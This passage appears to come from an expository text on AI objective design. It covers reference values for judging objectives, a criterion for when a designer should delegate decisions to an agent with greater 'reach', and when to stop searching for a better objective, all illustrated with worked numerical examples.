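Marklund and colleagues calculate these values for a grid of 48 by 48 squares, with one best square and one worst square. The reward falls with distance from the best square and rises with distance from the worst. People have already moved the world close to the best square, and without an agent they move it one step closer 80% of the time. With rewards discounted by 10% per step, the baseline value is about 7.8. About 4.1 of this comes from the good starting position and 3.7 from later improvements. The orthogonal value is zero, because a square chosen without regard to the designer's wishes is as likely to be near the worst square as the best.

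Their more realistic example is the building game *Minecraft*, in which a world might consist of a billion cells, each holding one of 440 types of block. One very short program fills every cell at random, and another fills them all with air. Neither produces a city anybody would want. A program would have to be much longer to describe beautiful parks and buildings, or to describe a city the designer hated, such as one built to look like giant spiders for somebody with a phobia of them. The orthogonal value is therefore far worse than what people have built, but far better than the worst case.

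This part of the argument is informal. Which distribution is simplest depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the ideal city had the shortest description. Marklund and colleagues consider such languages pathological and expect the argument to hold for all common ones. They leave open whether there is a deeper reason why simple worlds are undesirable.

They had earlier tried a lower reference point that resembled the primordial value in Marklund and colleagues' *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They dropped it because it depends on what a highly capable agent with an unrelated goal would do, which is often in dispute. They also reject the value of acting at random as a reference point. An agent that pressed random keys in *Minecraft* would barely affect the city, so the value of acting this way would be close to the baseline, but in another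 environment random actions could be ruinous.

The definition applies to expected performance, averaged over the designer's uncertainty about her own preferences as well as about the world. She could write her preferences down if she had enough time, but before she starts she doesn't know what she would write. Because the definition uses an average, a method of designing agents can satisfy it and still sometimes produce a disaster. In the established city, a method that achieved 100 nine times in ten and 40 the tenth time would average 94, which is above the baseline of 90. A designer who could deploy only one agent might reasonably want to know about the one-in-ten chance as well as the average.

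### Deciding whether to delegate a particular job

Whether an objective is better than having no agent also depends on the work the agent will do. Herrmann and colleagues propose a standard that averages over the problems likely to arise in a particular context, instead of total trust, which covers every possible problem.

Each problem in their method is a gamble to accept or reject. An error is either accepting a bad gamble and taking a loss, or rejecting a good one and missing a gain. The method weights each error by the amount at stake and by how likely the designer thinks it is. If she and the agent would face the same gambles, she should delegate when the agent's expected errors are no greater than her own, which is equivalent to comparing expected payoffs.

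But an agent may also face different problems than its designer would. Herrmann and colleagues call the range of problems an agent can access its "reach". For example, an AI system might take part in high-stakes automated negotiations that no person would have entered. To allow for this, the researchers score each party on the problems it would face and subtract the gains from good gambles it accepts, so a lower score is better.

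In the example, Alice and Bob have identical beliefs and preferences. Alice has access to three boxes and Bob to five. Each box holds one of its listed amounts, all equally likely, and Alice and Bob each open a box if the average of its listed amounts is at least zero.

| Box | Possible amounts | Average | Opened? | Who can reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6, 3, 9 | 2 | Yes | Both |
| 2 | −8, −4, 12 | 0 | Yes | Both |
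| 3 | −10, 2, 3 | −1.67 | No | Both |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | Yes | Bob |
| 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | Yes | Bob |

Alice's errors average 2.56 per box and her gains 2.67, so her score, errors minus gains, is −0.11. Bob's errors average 1.53 and his gains 3.10, so his score is −1.57. Alice should delegate to Bob because his score is lower, even though he judges the boxes no better than she does. Expected payoffs lead to the same conclusion, since Alice earns 0.67 per box and Bob earns 1.90.

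A delegate with enough extra reach could be worth using even if its objectives were much worse. If the worst option in every problem Bob faced were better for Alice than her own best option, she would gain by delegating even if he tried to harm her. But reach can also make delegation worse. Alice might trust Bob with any given problem and still refuse to delegate if he would mostly encounter worse problems than she would.

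The score can be misleading when the two parties face different payoffs. In another example by Herrmann and colleagues, a box is equally likely to hold −$400, $25, $100 or $225. The average is negative, so Alice leaves it closed. Bob can rule out one wrong amount before he decides, but he is risk-averse and charges Alice $50. Alice should delegate according to the score, but Bob's decisions earn her about $23 on average before the fee, so she would do better to keep the box closed.

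The two verdicts differ because the calculation for this example also credits each party with the losses it avoids. Including the fee in the contents of the box raises an avoided loss from $400 to $450, so the fee makes Bob look better whenever he is right to leave the box closed. A designer can avoid this problem by comparing expected payoffs directly, computing W(v) on the problems the agent would face and the baseline value on the problems she would face without the agent.

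### When to stop looking for a better objective

The designer can often tell that further search isn't worthwhile without knowing the best available objective, because she can calculate the first-best value, which no objective can exceed. With two kinds of offer, that value is 0.2 per decision, so an objective worth 0.1 can be improved by at most 0.1. If the agent will make 500 decisions, a search that costs more than 50 isn't worthwhile. A designer whose objective is worth −0.25 could gain up to 225 over the same decisions, and she could get 125 of that by switching the agent off.

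An objective that could earn the designer more may also be more likely to go wrong. Suppose she used a program to sort the offers and set a separate loss for each kind. If the program sorted perfectly, she would get the first-best 0.2. But when it missorts an offer the agent likes, that offer gets the low loss meant for the others, and the agent acts on it whatever the signal. Missorted offers of both kinds earn her −0.25 on average. The separate losses therefore beat a single loss of 10, which earns her 0.1, only if the program is right more than 78% of the time.

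Settling is riskier when the designer's estimate of W(v) rests on untested assumptions about the agent. If she assumes that the agent shares her beliefs, she will think that the faithful copy earns 0.2 and that no other objective would earn more. Counting how often the agent acts would not reveal the mistake. She expects it to act on half the offers, and it does, because it accepts all the offers of one kind and none of the other. She would notice the problem only if she counted the two kinds separately or looked at the results. Over a hundred offers, she would expect a gain of about 20 and get a loss of about 25, a difference too large to explain by bad luck.

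Herrmann and colleagues suggest treating repeated delegation as a learning problem of this sort. The designer sometimes decides for herself and sometimes delegates, and gradually favours whichever has worked better. In their preliminary simulations, this led to the right choice. They add that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise. A designer can accept losing 25 on routine offers to find out that her objective is poor, but the owner of the established city may have only one city on which to test hers.
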